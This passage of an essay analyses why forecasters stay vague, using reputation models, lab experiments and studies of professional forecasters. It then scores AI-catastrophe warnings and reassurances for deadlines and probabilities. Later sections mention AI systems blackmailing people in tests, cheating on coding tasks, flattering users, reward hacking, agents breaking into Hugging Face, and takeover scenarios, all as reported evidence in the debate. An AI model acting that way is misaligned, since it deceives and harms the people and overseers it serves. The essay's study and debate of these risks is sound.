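An observer can learn more by changing who sees the forecast and when. In an anonymous survey with public results, nobody can credit or blame the forecaster, but people can still act on her answer, exploit it or panic. If she instead signs her forecast and seals it in an envelope until after the event, people will judge her by it later, but it can't affect what they do beforehand.

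A forecaster who gives a date in the survey but refuses to put one in the envelope is probably protecting her reputation. If she does the reverse, she is probably worried about her effect on the audience. If she can't give a date in either, she may not know one. The table applies the same reasoning to the other motives. Its entries follow from the mechanisms described above, but none of the researchers discussed here tested them this way.

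| Reason for vagueness | Anonymous but published | Signed but sealed | What makes her more exact | Where she is vaguest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting her reputation | Exact | Vague | A smaller penalty for public errors | Claims likely to prove wrong |
| Wanting a particular decision | Vague, if the decision-maker reads it | Exact | Aims closer to the listener's | Claims that favour her side |
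| Vague knowledge | Vague, or an unstable number | The same | New evidence, or a nearer event | Wherever evidence is poor, good news or bad |
| Preventing exploitation | Vague, if the listener can tell whose limit it is | Exact | The listener has already acted | Answers the listener could exploit |
| Keeping room to act | No settled plan to give | The same | She has made her decision | Her own plans |
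| Joint statement | Each signatory exact | Each signatory exact | Fewer or more like-minded signatories | Points on which signatories disagree |
| Fear of false precision | A number only with caveats | A number with a range | More expert readers | Any figure that readers may over-trust |
| Fear of changing behaviour | No date | A date | The audience can no longer react | Dates that could cause panic or complacency |

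One weakness of the survey is that people with vague knowledge will type a number if the form requires one. To check for this, an observer can ask the same forecaster again a month later in different words, such as by requesting the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. If her first answers implied 2035 and her second imply 2070, with no news in between, she had no exact date to hide. Anonymous forecasters may also take less care with their answers, since nobody will reward them for accuracy.

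A change in how closely people check forecasts can also help show whether a forecaster is being vague to protect her reputation. Suppose a newspaper starts publishing a league table of forecasters, and one of them stops giving dates although her evidence is the same as before. Concern for her reputation could explain the change, since her knowledge is no vaguer than it was. But a forecaster who keeps giving dates may care just as much about her reputation. Backus and Little's consultants, for example, responded to outcome checks by guessing confidently.

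The effect of higher stakes is harder to interpret. Higher stakes make an error more embarrassing, but they also give an adviser more reason to influence the decision and to gather evidence. Any of these could make her vaguer or more exact.

### Why the wording is not enough

Forecasters can give the same vague warning for different reasons. Suppose that among those who give undated warnings, 40 per cent are protecting their reputations, 30 per cent don't know the date and 30 per cent fear causing a panic. Because all of them leave out the date, its absence doesn't help an observer work out which reason applies to a particular forecaster.

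Now suppose that one of them gives a stable date in the anonymous survey. If 80 per cent of the reputation-protectors would do that, and 20 per cent of each of the other groups, the probability that she is protecting her reputation becomes

0.32 / (0.32 + 0.06 + 0.06) ≈ 73 per cent

These invented numbers illustrate the kind of evidence an observer needs. Even a fairly good test leaves a more than one in four chance that she was vague for another reason.

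A person can also be vague for more than one reason. Suppose a volcanologist says in public only that a mountain will erupt one day. In the anonymous survey she repeatedly gives a range of 10 to 60 years, and she won't put that range in a signed envelope. The range is wide because she is uncertain, but her refusal to sign it suggests she is also concerned for her reputation. Better evidence about the volcano would narrow the range without making her more willing to publish it. Ending the penalty for public errors might persuade her to publish the range, but wouldn't narrow it.

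In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, concern for policy and concern for reputation each give a leader a reason to be vague, but a mix of the two can lead her to be clear. So a precise statement doesn't prove that its author has no reason to be vague.

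## Check the models against experiments and professional forecasters

Researchers can't tell from a published forecast what the forecaster privately believed. In a laboratory, they can give her the evidence themselves, so they know when she misreports it.

### Balls with hidden cores

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) ran the basic reputation model as an experiment with 94 participants at Bocconi University in Milan, who each played a reporter or an evaluator. In every round a computer picked a ball from one of two equally likely urns. Each ball had a visible shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. In the "informative" urn, shell and core always matched, while in the "uninformative" urn the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. The reporter saw the shell and reported its colour. The evaluator heard her report, saw the core and estimated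 the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter's pay rose with this estimate, so an estimate of 60 per cent earned her 60 cents.

The shell stands for the forecaster's private signal, the core for the event and the urn for her ability. In some rounds 60 per cent of the cores were blue and in others 80 per cent. An orange shell has an orange core two times in three when 60 per cent of cores are blue, but only three times in seven when 80 per cent are. The signal is right 75 per cent of the time on average, so the honesty condition for two signals holds in the first case and fails in the second. To keep the task simple, reporters had to tell the truth about blue shells, and they decided before each round whether to lie about orange ones.

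Once they had some experience, reporters chose to be honest 49 per cent of the time when 60 per cent of the cores were blue, and 37 per cent of the time when 80 per cent were. The difference is statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicts, but the theory is less accurate about how much people lied. With 80 per cent blue cores, lying is the only equilibrium, and given how evaluators behaved, it raised the expected rating of a reporter with an orange shell by about 10 percentage points. Reporters still chose honesty more than a third of the time. With 60 per cent blue cores, honesty is an equilibrium and would have earned 2.4 points more than lying, but reporters chose to lie about half the time.

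Individual reporters differed widely from these averages. About 41 per cent mostly lied in both conditions, and 30 per cent were mostly honest in both. Only 15 per cent switched, as the theory predicts, from mostly honest to mostly dishonest, so a fairly small group may account for most of the difference between 49 and 37 per cent.

Lying made the reports much less useful. When 80 per cent of the cores are blue, a report of "blue" raises the probability of a blue core to 92 per cent if reporters are honest, but only to 83 per cent if they lie as often as these reporters did.

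The evaluators understood part of this. The table compares their average ratings with those of an ideal evaluator who uses Bayes' rule and knows how often reporters lie.

| Report, then core | Average rating, 60% blue cores | Ideal rating | Average rating, 80% blue cores | Ideal rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, blue | 54 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Blue, orange | 35 | 40 | 30 | 44 |
| Orange, orange | 59 | 67 | 59 | 67 |
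| Orange, blue | 15 | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Evaluators made their largest error on reports of "blue" when 80 per cent of the cores were blue and the core turned out to be orange. They gave these reporters a rating of 30. The correct rating was 44, because many of the reporters had seen an orange shell, which matched the core, and lied about it.

Meloso and colleagues suggest that evaluators mistook accuracy for honesty. When most cores are blue, a report of "blue" usually comes true whoever makes it. The evaluators' ratings imply that they thought reporters were more honest in this condition, but the reporters were less honest. In the theory, the evaluator knows the forecaster's habits, but these evaluators hadn't learned them after dozens of rounds. They also overreacted to errors, which made lying less attractive but didn't stop it.

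Meloso and colleagues also replaced the human evaluators with computer programs. When the program treated every report as honest, honest reporting rose to about 66 per cent if 60 per cent of the cores were blue, but stayed at about a third if 80 per cent were. When the program had to learn from experience how honest reporters were, reporters behaved much as they had with human evaluators. Honest reporting therefore depended on how much the evaluator trusted reports, as well as on the prior.

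In *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Todesco quotes Ottaviani's advice that firms should trust experts more when the outcome is more uncertain. By that rule, an expert's assurance that a rare disaster won't happen deserves less trust than her forecast of a close election. But the experiment provides little evidence about vagueness, because reporters had to answer "blue" or "orange" and couldn't hedge or decline. All of them were also paid according to an evaluator's opinion, so the experiment compares reports under two priors but can't show how forecasters with a reputation to protect differ from those without one.

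### Allowing people to be imprecise

In *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness*, Wood (2022) let people choose how exact to be, though their motive was to influence a decision. The 42 participants, mostly business undergraduates at Clemson University, played a game like the one between the engineer and the council. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message to a receiver, who then had to guess the number. The receiver earned the most for guessing correctly, while the sender earned the most if the guess was two too high. Theory predicts that when their interests differ this much, the messages will convey no information.

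In some rounds the sender could name only a single number, and in others she could also give one of three ranges, "1, 2 or 3", "2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4 or 5". When she had to be exact, she said "5" 51 per cent of the time, and told the truth about lower numbers only 15 per cent of the time. When ranges were available, claims of "5" fell to 34 per cent. Senders used ranges for 45 per cent of their messages, and 57 per cent of those ranges included the true number.

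Exact messages were more reliable when ranges were also possible. The true number behind a "4" averaged 3.4, compared with 2.5 when only exact messages were possible. Receivers also trusted a "5" more, and their average guess rose from about 3.5 to 3.8.

Wood estimates that about a quarter of participants were moderately honest, meaning that they would mislead a receiver but disliked lying outright. If such a sender sees a 1, she can exaggerate without lying by saying "1, 2 or 3". If she must name one number, she may well say "3". When ranges are allowed, senders like her use them instead of false exact claims, so fewer of the exact messages are lies. Wood finds that honesty explains only part of the improvement. Even senders with no scruples often prefer a range when the number is low, and people seem to think fewer steps ahead when the game is more complicated, so receivers are more trusting.

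In Wood's game vagueness often replaced a lie, so requiring everyone to be exact may produce more false figures instead of more information. Where people can't lie, the same requirement can make them more informative. Wood cites an experiment by Deversi and colleagues in which senders could only make true statements. The senders used vague statements in place of the exact truth to exploit naive receivers, who learned more when every statement had to be exact.

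Neither experiment tests career concerns. Wood's senders met a new partner in each round, so they had no reputation to gain or lose. They also conveyed more information than the theory predicts, whereas Bocconi's reporters, when 60 per cent of the cores were blue, conveyed less than the honest equilibrium allows.

### What forecasters' errors reveal

Economists can't see a professional forecaster's private evidence, so they look for patterns in her errors. Suppose she predicts growth of 4 per cent when the consensus is 3. If 4 is her honest best estimate, actual growth should be above and below it about equally often. Growth will more often exceed 4 if she has moved her forecast towards the consensus, and more often fall short of 4 if she has exaggerated to stand out.

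Marinovic and colleagues reviewed such tests and found mixed results. Chen and Jiang (2006) and Bernhardt and colleagues (2006) concluded that financial analysts exaggerate. Other researchers found that less experienced analysts stay closer to the consensus, as the theory predicts for people who are still building a reputation. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010) found that markets react more to share recommendations far from the consensus, which also suggests that analysts usually stay near it.

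Marinovic and colleagues analysed 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth that *BusinessWeek* published between 1972 and 2004. They estimated that forecasters gave their private evidence a weight of 0.27, when they should have given it 0.13 and the common expectation the rest. If everyone expected growth of 3 per cent and a forecaster's evidence pointed to 6, her honest forecast would have been 3.4 per cent, but she would have published 3.8.

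This is the opposite of the pull towards the prior. Their model combines a concern for reputation with competition to be the most accurate forecaster, and the estimated weight on reputation was so small that it could be zero. But a forecaster who exaggerates may still be thinking of her career, because she gains little from being right along with everybody else if most of the attention goes to whoever comes closest.

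Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may not be strategic, since a forecaster who overrates her own evidence will also give it too much weight. They add that forecasters may start with different beliefs or use different models of the economy, which would make them appear to exaggerate more than they do.

Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, tried to separate these explanations by distinguishing public news from each forecaster's own information. They studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia sends to about 40 forecasters every quarter. Forecasters overreacted to their own information but underreacted to public news, such as the average forecast from the previous survey. A forecaster who hopes to be right when her rivals are wrong would do both.

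They then ran the same test on the Federal Reserve's internal Greenbook forecasts, which stay confidential for five years, and found neither bias. They reached the same conclusion in the journal version, Gemmi and Valchev (2026). In the earlier version they estimated that real disagreement among forecasters is 20 to 80 per cent smaller than it appears in the survey. By their estimates, the exaggeration also makes the average forecast 30 to 100 per cent more precise, because the average relies less on public news that may mislead everyone, while errors in the forecasters' own information largely cancel out.

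The Philadelphia survey is anonymous, so forecasters have no obvious reason to exaggerate in it. But many of them also publish forecasts elsewhere, and Gemmi and Valchev present evidence that they submit the same figures to the survey for convenience. Marinovic and colleagues heard the same from people in the industry, and found that forecasts were even more spread out in the anonymous survey than in one that named the forecasters. An anonymous survey therefore tests motive better if it asks a question the forecaster hasn't already answered in public.

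Other economists think overconfidence explains the errors better. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster Misbehavior*, examined forecasts of growth and inflation from the same survey and found that forecasters overreact to both public news and private information. They compared two explanations, overconfidence and a wish to stand out, and only overconfidence fitted the evidence. Gemmi and Valchev reply that their own method isolates the part of public news that surprised each forecaster, which is the part that should change her forecast.

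Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in private information explains biases in professional forecasts*, also favour overconfidence in private information as the explanation. A forecaster who overrates her own evidence will give too little weight to public news, which is what Gemmi and Valchev found. Gemmi and Valchev's case for strategy therefore relies heavily on the comparison with the Federal Reserve. The Fed's confidential forecasts don't compete for publicity, but a large staff produces them, and colleagues may correct one another's overconfidence.

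An experiment described on the Social Science Prediction Platform could separate the two explanations more directly. It uses a monthly survey of financial experts run by ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim. Randomly chosen experts learn what share of the other forecasters previously gave a lower forecast of German growth than they did. A forecaster who only wants to be accurate might move towards the others after learning that she is far from them, while one who wants to stand out should move away after learning that she is in the middle.

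Respondents in all these surveys give a number for a stated period, so their answers can show exaggeration or caution but not vagueness. The study of analysts' prose discussed in the last section comes closer to testing for vagueness, but either vague knowledge or concern for reputation could explain its results.

### How audiences treat a failed forecast

Vague wording protects a forecaster's reputation only if her audience judges a failed forecast less harshly when it was vague. Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested this in three online experiments in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*. In the first, 291 people read about an erupting volcano. Some read that a volcanologist thought the lava was "unlikely" to reach 3.5 km, others read that there was a "20% likelihood" it would, and two further groups saw both the word and the number. Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness,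 learned that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km, and rated her again.

She lost credibility in every group, but she lost the most when she had said only "unlikely" and the least when she had given only the number. When she had put the number in brackets after the word, she still lost significantly more than with the number alone.

In the second experiment, which involved 243 people and forecasts of a flood or forest fire, "10–30% likelihood" protected the forecaster about as well as "20% likelihood", and both did better than the vaguest wording, "unlikely". In the third, with 246 people, narrowing the range to 15–25% made no significant difference.

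The reason may have been the word "unlikely" rather than vagueness itself. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, so people feel misled when it does. In earlier studies they cite, people saw a chart of possible distances and then completed sentences such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance longer than any on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant "impossible". A vague phrase that draws attention to the event, such as "a chance", might therefore do as well as a number. Jenkins and Harris (2018), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, also found that people judged a forecast less correct when its wording directed attention away from what happened.

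Someone who warns of a disaster usually risks calling it likely when it then doesn't happen. A 2017 experiment, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, tested both this error and the opposite one, in which an event called unlikely does happen. Jenkins and colleagues report that when a "likely" event failed to occur, words and numbers preserved credibility equally well. So this evidence doesn't suggest that a warner protects her reputation by replacing "80 per cent" with "likely".

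A range did help the forecaster in one study that Jenkins and colleagues cite. Dieckmann and colleagues (2010) asked people about forecasts of a terrorist attack. When the forecast proved wrong, participants blamed the forecaster less and found her more credible if she had given a range instead of a single percentage. The evidence that audiences punish precision is therefore mixed. It also comes from people who read about imaginary experts, without a long record to judge or a decision to make about whom to hire. In the three volcano, flood and fire experiments, they read about only one failure.

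Forecasters may still choose words because they expect audiences to punish them for giving numbers, whether or not audiences actually do. Jenkins and colleagues cite Erev and Cohen (1990), who found that people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them as words. This may help explain why the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote "serious possibility" without a figure in 1951. But people can also prefer words because words are easier to produce or because what they know is vague, so the preference doesn't show that intelligence analysts feared for their reputations. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* advises experts to give numbers when they make forecasts and careful arguments when they give advice, but an undated warning is often meant as both a forecast and advice.

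### Would forecasters leave out the date?

There is good evidence that incentives distort reports. In an experiment in Milan, people lied more in their reports when lying paid better. Professional forecasters make errthat honest and well-judged estimates wouldn't contain, though overconfidence may explain many of these errors. But none of these studies let forecasters choose whether to give a date, so they don't test whether experts omit dates to protect their reputations.

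A variant of the ball experiment could test whether concern for reputation makes forecasters vague about timing. Suppose the computer will produce an orange ball either once in the next 40 draws or not at all, and a reporter receives a clue about whether and when. She can say "orange by draw 20" or only "orange eventually". Researchers would pay half the reporters according to an evaluator's rating of their ability and the other half a flat fee. If reporters with the same clues say "eventually" more often when their pay depends on the rating, concern for reputation is the likely cause. A third group, whose evaluators never see the later draws, would show whether reporters were avoiding a check on their forecast or only trying to sound cautious.

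Company managers could provide a test outside the laboratory, because many choose whether to forecast earnings as a single figure or a range. A researcher could check whether the same manager gives wider ranges, or stops giving figures, when her job becomes less secure. But her job is often least secure when earnings are hardest to predict, which would give her an honest reason to widen the range. A better test would use a change that threatens her job without affecting the business, such as a new owner known for replacing managers.

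## Apply the test to warnings of AI catastrophe

Critics often complain that nothing could prove warnings of AI catastrophe wrong. Anyone can check whether this is true of a particular warning by asking four questions about its wording. Would two strangers who followed the news agree on whether the event had happened? Does the speaker give a deadline after which the forecast would be wrong if the event hadn't happened? Does the speaker give a probability, even a rough one? And does the speaker name anything people could observe earlier that would make the catastrophe look more or less likely?

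The tables below show the answers for ten prominent warnings and five reassurances, most of them from 2026. Words like "could" and "high" don't count as figures. Each row describes only one statement, and most of the speakers have said more elsewhere.

### Ten warnings

In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, everyone will die. Datta (2026) quotes the 2023 statement in a review of the book that has the same title.

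Senior people at AI companies have been less specific. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that "something will go wrong with someone's AI system" (Scripps News, *'Gambling with our lives'*). In September, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, called for "extreme caution" (Outlook India, *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*).

That same month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that his post had more than 150 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), agreed with Coxon and put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t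 added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in October Soares gave better-than-even odds that humanity has less than ten years left.

Three more warnings date from November. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told a lecture audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) contains the text. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, thought there was "maybe" a 20 per cent chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes him and summarises a new forecast from the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts AI progress.

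| Warning | Event | Deadline | Probability | Earlier sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' statement, 2023 | Human extinction | None | None | None |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence | None | Near certainty, but no figure | Disputed |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Unclear | None | None | None |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | Unclear | None | None | None |
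| Coxon, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | "Could" | None in the post |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | September 2036 | Over 10% | None |
| Soares, October 2026 | The end of humanity | October 2036 | Over 50% | None |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI systems run the world and nobody can stop them | November 2029 | "High" | Much faster AI progress within a year or two |
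| Shlegeris, November 2026 | Misaligned AI ends normal life | November 2027 | About 20% | None |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | "A very bad position" | None | None | An AI that matches a laboratory's researchers, in 2027 |

Four of the ten warnings are therefore entirely open-ended, and the AI Futures Project gives a date only for a step before the catastrophe. The other five set a deadline for the catastrophe itself, and three of those also give a probability. A different choice of ten could easily change these counts, but some people who warn of AI catastrophe do give dates or odds.

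Amodei describes his event so broadly that it may already have happened. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he could fairly say this was the kind of event he meant. Coxon's deadline rules out less than it seems to. If the decade ends without a catastrophe, he can still say that AI could have killed everyone. He was also describing what other people believe, which a journalist could check now by asking them.

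Numerical estimates can be vague too. Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" covers both 11 and 90, and Scripps News misreported it as under 10 per cent. Christiano also mentioned a "coin flip", which was his estimate for a world that develops AI in the fastest and easiest way it can. That estimate had no deadline and wasn't the probability of his three-year forecast.

Even so, figures show disagreements that vague wording hides. Hubinger, Soares and Shlegeris could all sign the same vague letter, like the six geologists, but their estimates differ. If the danger were the same every year, Hubinger's estimate would imply at least a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and Soares's nearly 7 per cent. Shlegeris's figure is 20 per cent for one year, although his event is broader, including wars and the release of bioweapons.

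A decade without catastrophe would not settle much either. Suppose a listener is evenly split between Hubinger's estimate, taken as exactly 10 per cent, and a sceptic's view that the chance is practically zero. If everyone is alive in 2036, his confidence in Hubinger's figure should fall from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 47 per cent. If he were instead split between the sceptic and Soares, whose estimate is taken as exactly 50 per cent, his confidence in Soares's figure should fall to about 33 per cent. Hubinger's forecast has a date and a number, so people can score it, but they will learn very little from the result about whether his estimate was right.

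### Five reassurances

Some researchers have become less worried. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that people will have time to notice and correct faults in AI systems before any system is powerful enough to take over.

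Officials have been more dismissive. After the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever people can). His colleague David Sacks said the doomsayers had been wrong. Both remarks appear in Lovely's article in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*. A reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum gave the most precise of the five reassurances.

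| Reassurance | Event | Deadline | Probability | Earlier sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | Extinction caused by AI | None | 5–8% | None |
| Garriga-Alonso | No new model gains a decisive advantage over everyone else | None | None | AI progress stays smooth |
| Barnett and colleagues, November 2025 | People correct AI's faults in time | None | None | A period when AI can resist control only in some situations |
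| Krishnan | General AI isn't imminent | None | None | None |
| Forum reader, 2026 | One person or AI has more power than all others combined | Ten years | Under 0.001% | None |

Only one of these five reassurances has a deadline, so they are more open-ended than the warnings. The sample is too small to show that reassurances are vaguer in general, but critics who object to undated warnings should also object to the undated reassurances.

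The forum reader's figure is exact, but when another reader asked about it, he called it "just a guess", though one he endorsed. Dalrymple doesn't specify a period for his figure. If it covers all future time, a century without a catastrophe can't contradict it. Krishnan's statement has a similar problem, because there is no agreed length of time within which an "imminent" event must happen.

Garriga-Alonso's statement is riskier than the table suggests because, unlike an undated warning, a claim that something will never happen can be proved wrong. If a single new model gained a decisive advantage, it would disprove his claim at once, as long as people survived to notice.

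Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) bases a different kind of reassurance on the record of earlier predictions. Nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming were each predicted to destroy civilisation, and none has. This record is fair evidence about predictions of mass starvation, because a famine would leave survivors who remembered that the prediction came true. It is weaker evidence about human extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on a correct prediction. Anyone who reviews past predictions of extinction will therefore find that they all failed, however good they were.

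### What each speaker may gain

The forecaster in the basic model wants only to look accurate. Coxon may have wanted to warn the public, influence his former colleagues or become known, and his post doesn't show which. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares. He therefore gains nothing from raising the company's value, but we can't judge his evidence by that.

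Soares has made a larger sacrifice. He hasn't paid into his retirement account for ten years because he doesn't expect to need it. If he is wrong, he will be poorer in old age, which makes this like the forfeits described earlier. His decision is good evidence that he believes his warning, but it isn't evidence that the warning is correct.

Yudkowsky and Soares also want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which makes them more like the engineer who wanted more spent on flood defences than like an analyst judged on her record. The founders of Mechanize have an interest in the opposite decision. They begin their essay by saying that critics accuse their work of endangering the world, and they presumably want to continue that work. An adviser who wants a particular decision may still be right and sincere.

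Company leaders have several audiences, including investors, regulators and their own staff. Like the health minister with a published rule for closing schools, a company leader may avoid giving a figure that would commit him to act. The tech critic Paris Marx has suggested another motive, that talk of apocalypse makes AI products seem more powerful than they are. Wennerberg mentions this view but presumes that safety researchers mean what they say.

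| Kind of speaker | Possible rewards | Closest model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting groups, such as the AI Futures Project | A reputation for accuracy | Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecaster | Readers start from very different priors |
| Researchers who explain their uncertainty, such as Christiano | Respect from experts who can judge how hard the question is | Backus and Little's consultant | He gave a rough figure anyway |
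| Campaigners, such as Yudkowsky and Soares | Influence over policy | Crawford and Sobel's adviser | Their main claim is extreme, while the adviser's messages are coarse |
| Company leaders | Freedom to act, and the trust of investors and regulators | Cheng and colleagues' leader | They describe dangers as well as their own plans |
| Staff who speak out, such as Coxon and Hubinger | Credit for candour, attention, or standing among colleagues | None fits closely | Loyalty and candour may pull in opposite directions |
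| Sceptical founders and officials | Freedom to carry on, or lighter rules | Crawford and Sobel's adviser | Some may care mainly about being right |

Christiano most resembles the good consultant who is asked a question that can't be answered. He said that nobody has a quantitative model of an AI takeover or a set of similar past events to count, so any figure is a personal opinion. Other experts can check now whether such a model or set of events exists.

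### Who will be there to judge

Extinction would leave nobody to reward a correct warning, but only some of these warnings are about extinction. Christiano defined a takeover as a situation where people could no more stop AI systems than an ordinary person could stop the American army. He thought many people would probably die, but others might survive and remember who had warned them. Most people would survive some of the outcomes Shlegeris described. Everyone will also be able to see whether an AI can match a laboratory's researchers by the end of 2027.

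These forecasters can therefore gain from being right, as the forecasters of the strike and the dam could. The gain may be small, since people who have just lost control of the world will have more urgent concerns than crediting the researcher who predicted it. But the no-audience problem can't explain vagueness when people would still be around to judge the forecast.

The models also assume that forecasters are rewarded after the outcome is known. Coxon received worldwide attention within two days, and Hubinger's forecast won't expire until 2036. A mid-career researcher may care much more about the next ten years than about her reputation afterwards. For her, a deadline ten years away is almost as safe as no deadline. Shlegeris took a bigger risk with his reputation, since his readers can check his forecast in a year.

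### Whose prior?

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the forecaster and the evaluator start with the same probability, which lets the evaluator infer the forecaster's evidence from her forecast. People don't share a starting probability for AI catastrophe. Two researchers might both say 10 per cent, one having started at 1 per cent and the other at 30 per cent. The first researcher's evidence must then have favoured catastrophe by about eleven to one, while the second's must have counted against it by nearly four to one. A listener who knows only the final figure can't tell whether the evidence raised or lowered the researcher's estimate.

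Audiences also differ in what they expect, so a 10 per cent chance of extinction may sound moderate inside Anthropic but extraordinary on television. Wennerberg writes that very few people outside a small community in and around San Francisco take the warnings very seriously. When he asked at a book event why protesters against data centres don't join forces with people worried about extinction, the audience laughed. By contrast, IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Coxon as saying that colleagues inside Anthropic describe the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity".

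This complicates the earlier argument that anyone who warns of an unlikely disaster has resisted the pressure to agree with her audience. If her colleagues already expect the disaster, a bold public warning may be conventional, and a researcher who tells them the danger is small may be the one risking her reputation. To judge how concern for reputation affects what a speaker says, one has to know whose opinion she cares about.

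### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett and colleagues have a more serious objection than the lack of a date. They want Yudkowsky and Soares's theory to also predict how earlier and weaker systems will behave, so that people can test it before a murderous superintelligence exists. If the theory makes predictions only about superintelligence, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

The book's claim is technically falsifiable, because it would be false if somebody built a superintelligence and everyone survived. But if the claim is true, running that test would kill the people who ran it. So it is more useful to ask whether we can observe anything beforehand that would be more likely if Yudkowsky and Soares were right than if they were wrong.

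They do offer evidence of this kind in an online appendix, which lists cases of AI systems blackmailing people in tests, cheating on programming tasks, flattering users excessively or encouraging delusions. Their theory is that training gives AI systems strange drives of their own, and they say it predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the cases fit at least as well with a theory that AI systems have picked up human drives.

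Yudkowsky and Soares also say that friendly behaviour is only weak evidence about an AI's real goals, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in homemade biscuits is planning to poison the office. One can always imagine a sinister motive, but the suspicion is unreasonable without specific evidence.

Both positions have some merit, but probability theory limits how far Yudkowsky and Soares can take theirs. Suppose their theory gave a 95 per cent chance that AI systems would behave badly in tests, while a rival theory gave 60 per cent. A reader who initially thought the two theories equally likely should give theirs a 61 per cent chance of being right after seeing bad behaviour, but only 11 per cent after seeing good behaviour. If unfriendly behaviour counts as evidence for their theory, friendly behaviour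 must count as evidence against it, though that evidence may be weak.

Similarly, a successful prediction does little to support one theory over another if everyone in the field already expected the result. Some readers think Yudkowsky's institute deserves praise for foreseeing that AI systems would find unwanted ways to earn rewards, but one reply to Barnett and colleagues points out that researchers had seen this as early as 1998. Those researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

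### Predicting the end without the date

Yudkowsky answers the charge by arguing that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. Defenders often give the example of a beginner playing the best chess program, who can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will beat her. They say one can likewise expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity without knowing how or when.

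Radioactive decay is a more exact example. If an atom has a half-life of one hour, the chance that it decays in any particular minute is never much above 1 per cent, yet it is almost certain to decay within a day. A physicist who refused to name the minute would not be evasive, but she could still give a 50 per cent chance of decay within an hour and a 75 per cent chance within two. A forecaster who is uncertain about timing likewise has a good reason not to name a single date, but she should still give odds for different dates if she has them.

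The physicist also knows the half-life because people have watched many similar atoms decay, and the beginner knows that chess programs have won thousands of games, but nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity. Critics add that people who can predict an end point can usually predict something along the way. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky on the nights before.

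S.K., a reader who answered the essay almost line by line, offers two further replies. The first is that no existing AI could survive without people or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying. If so, we can infer little about what more powerful systems will do from how rarely we catch current ones plotting against humanity. This argument is reasonable, but it implies that evidence against the theory may arrive only when it is too late to use.

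The other reply is that some people do describe earlier stages. S.K. points to the scenario AI 2027, which says its story would be more hopeful if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reasoned in readable English. People could check that before a catastrophe. This example doesn't defend the book from the charge, since different people wrote the scenario, but it does answer anyone who extends the charge to all warnings.

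Other defenders drop the claim that AI would have strange drives. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that a superintelligence would be dangerous if its goals differed from ours at all, even if they were entirely human. Many people would indeed be nervous about giving one person unlimited power. But this version is harder to test beforehand, because evidence that AI systems have human drives no longer counts against it.

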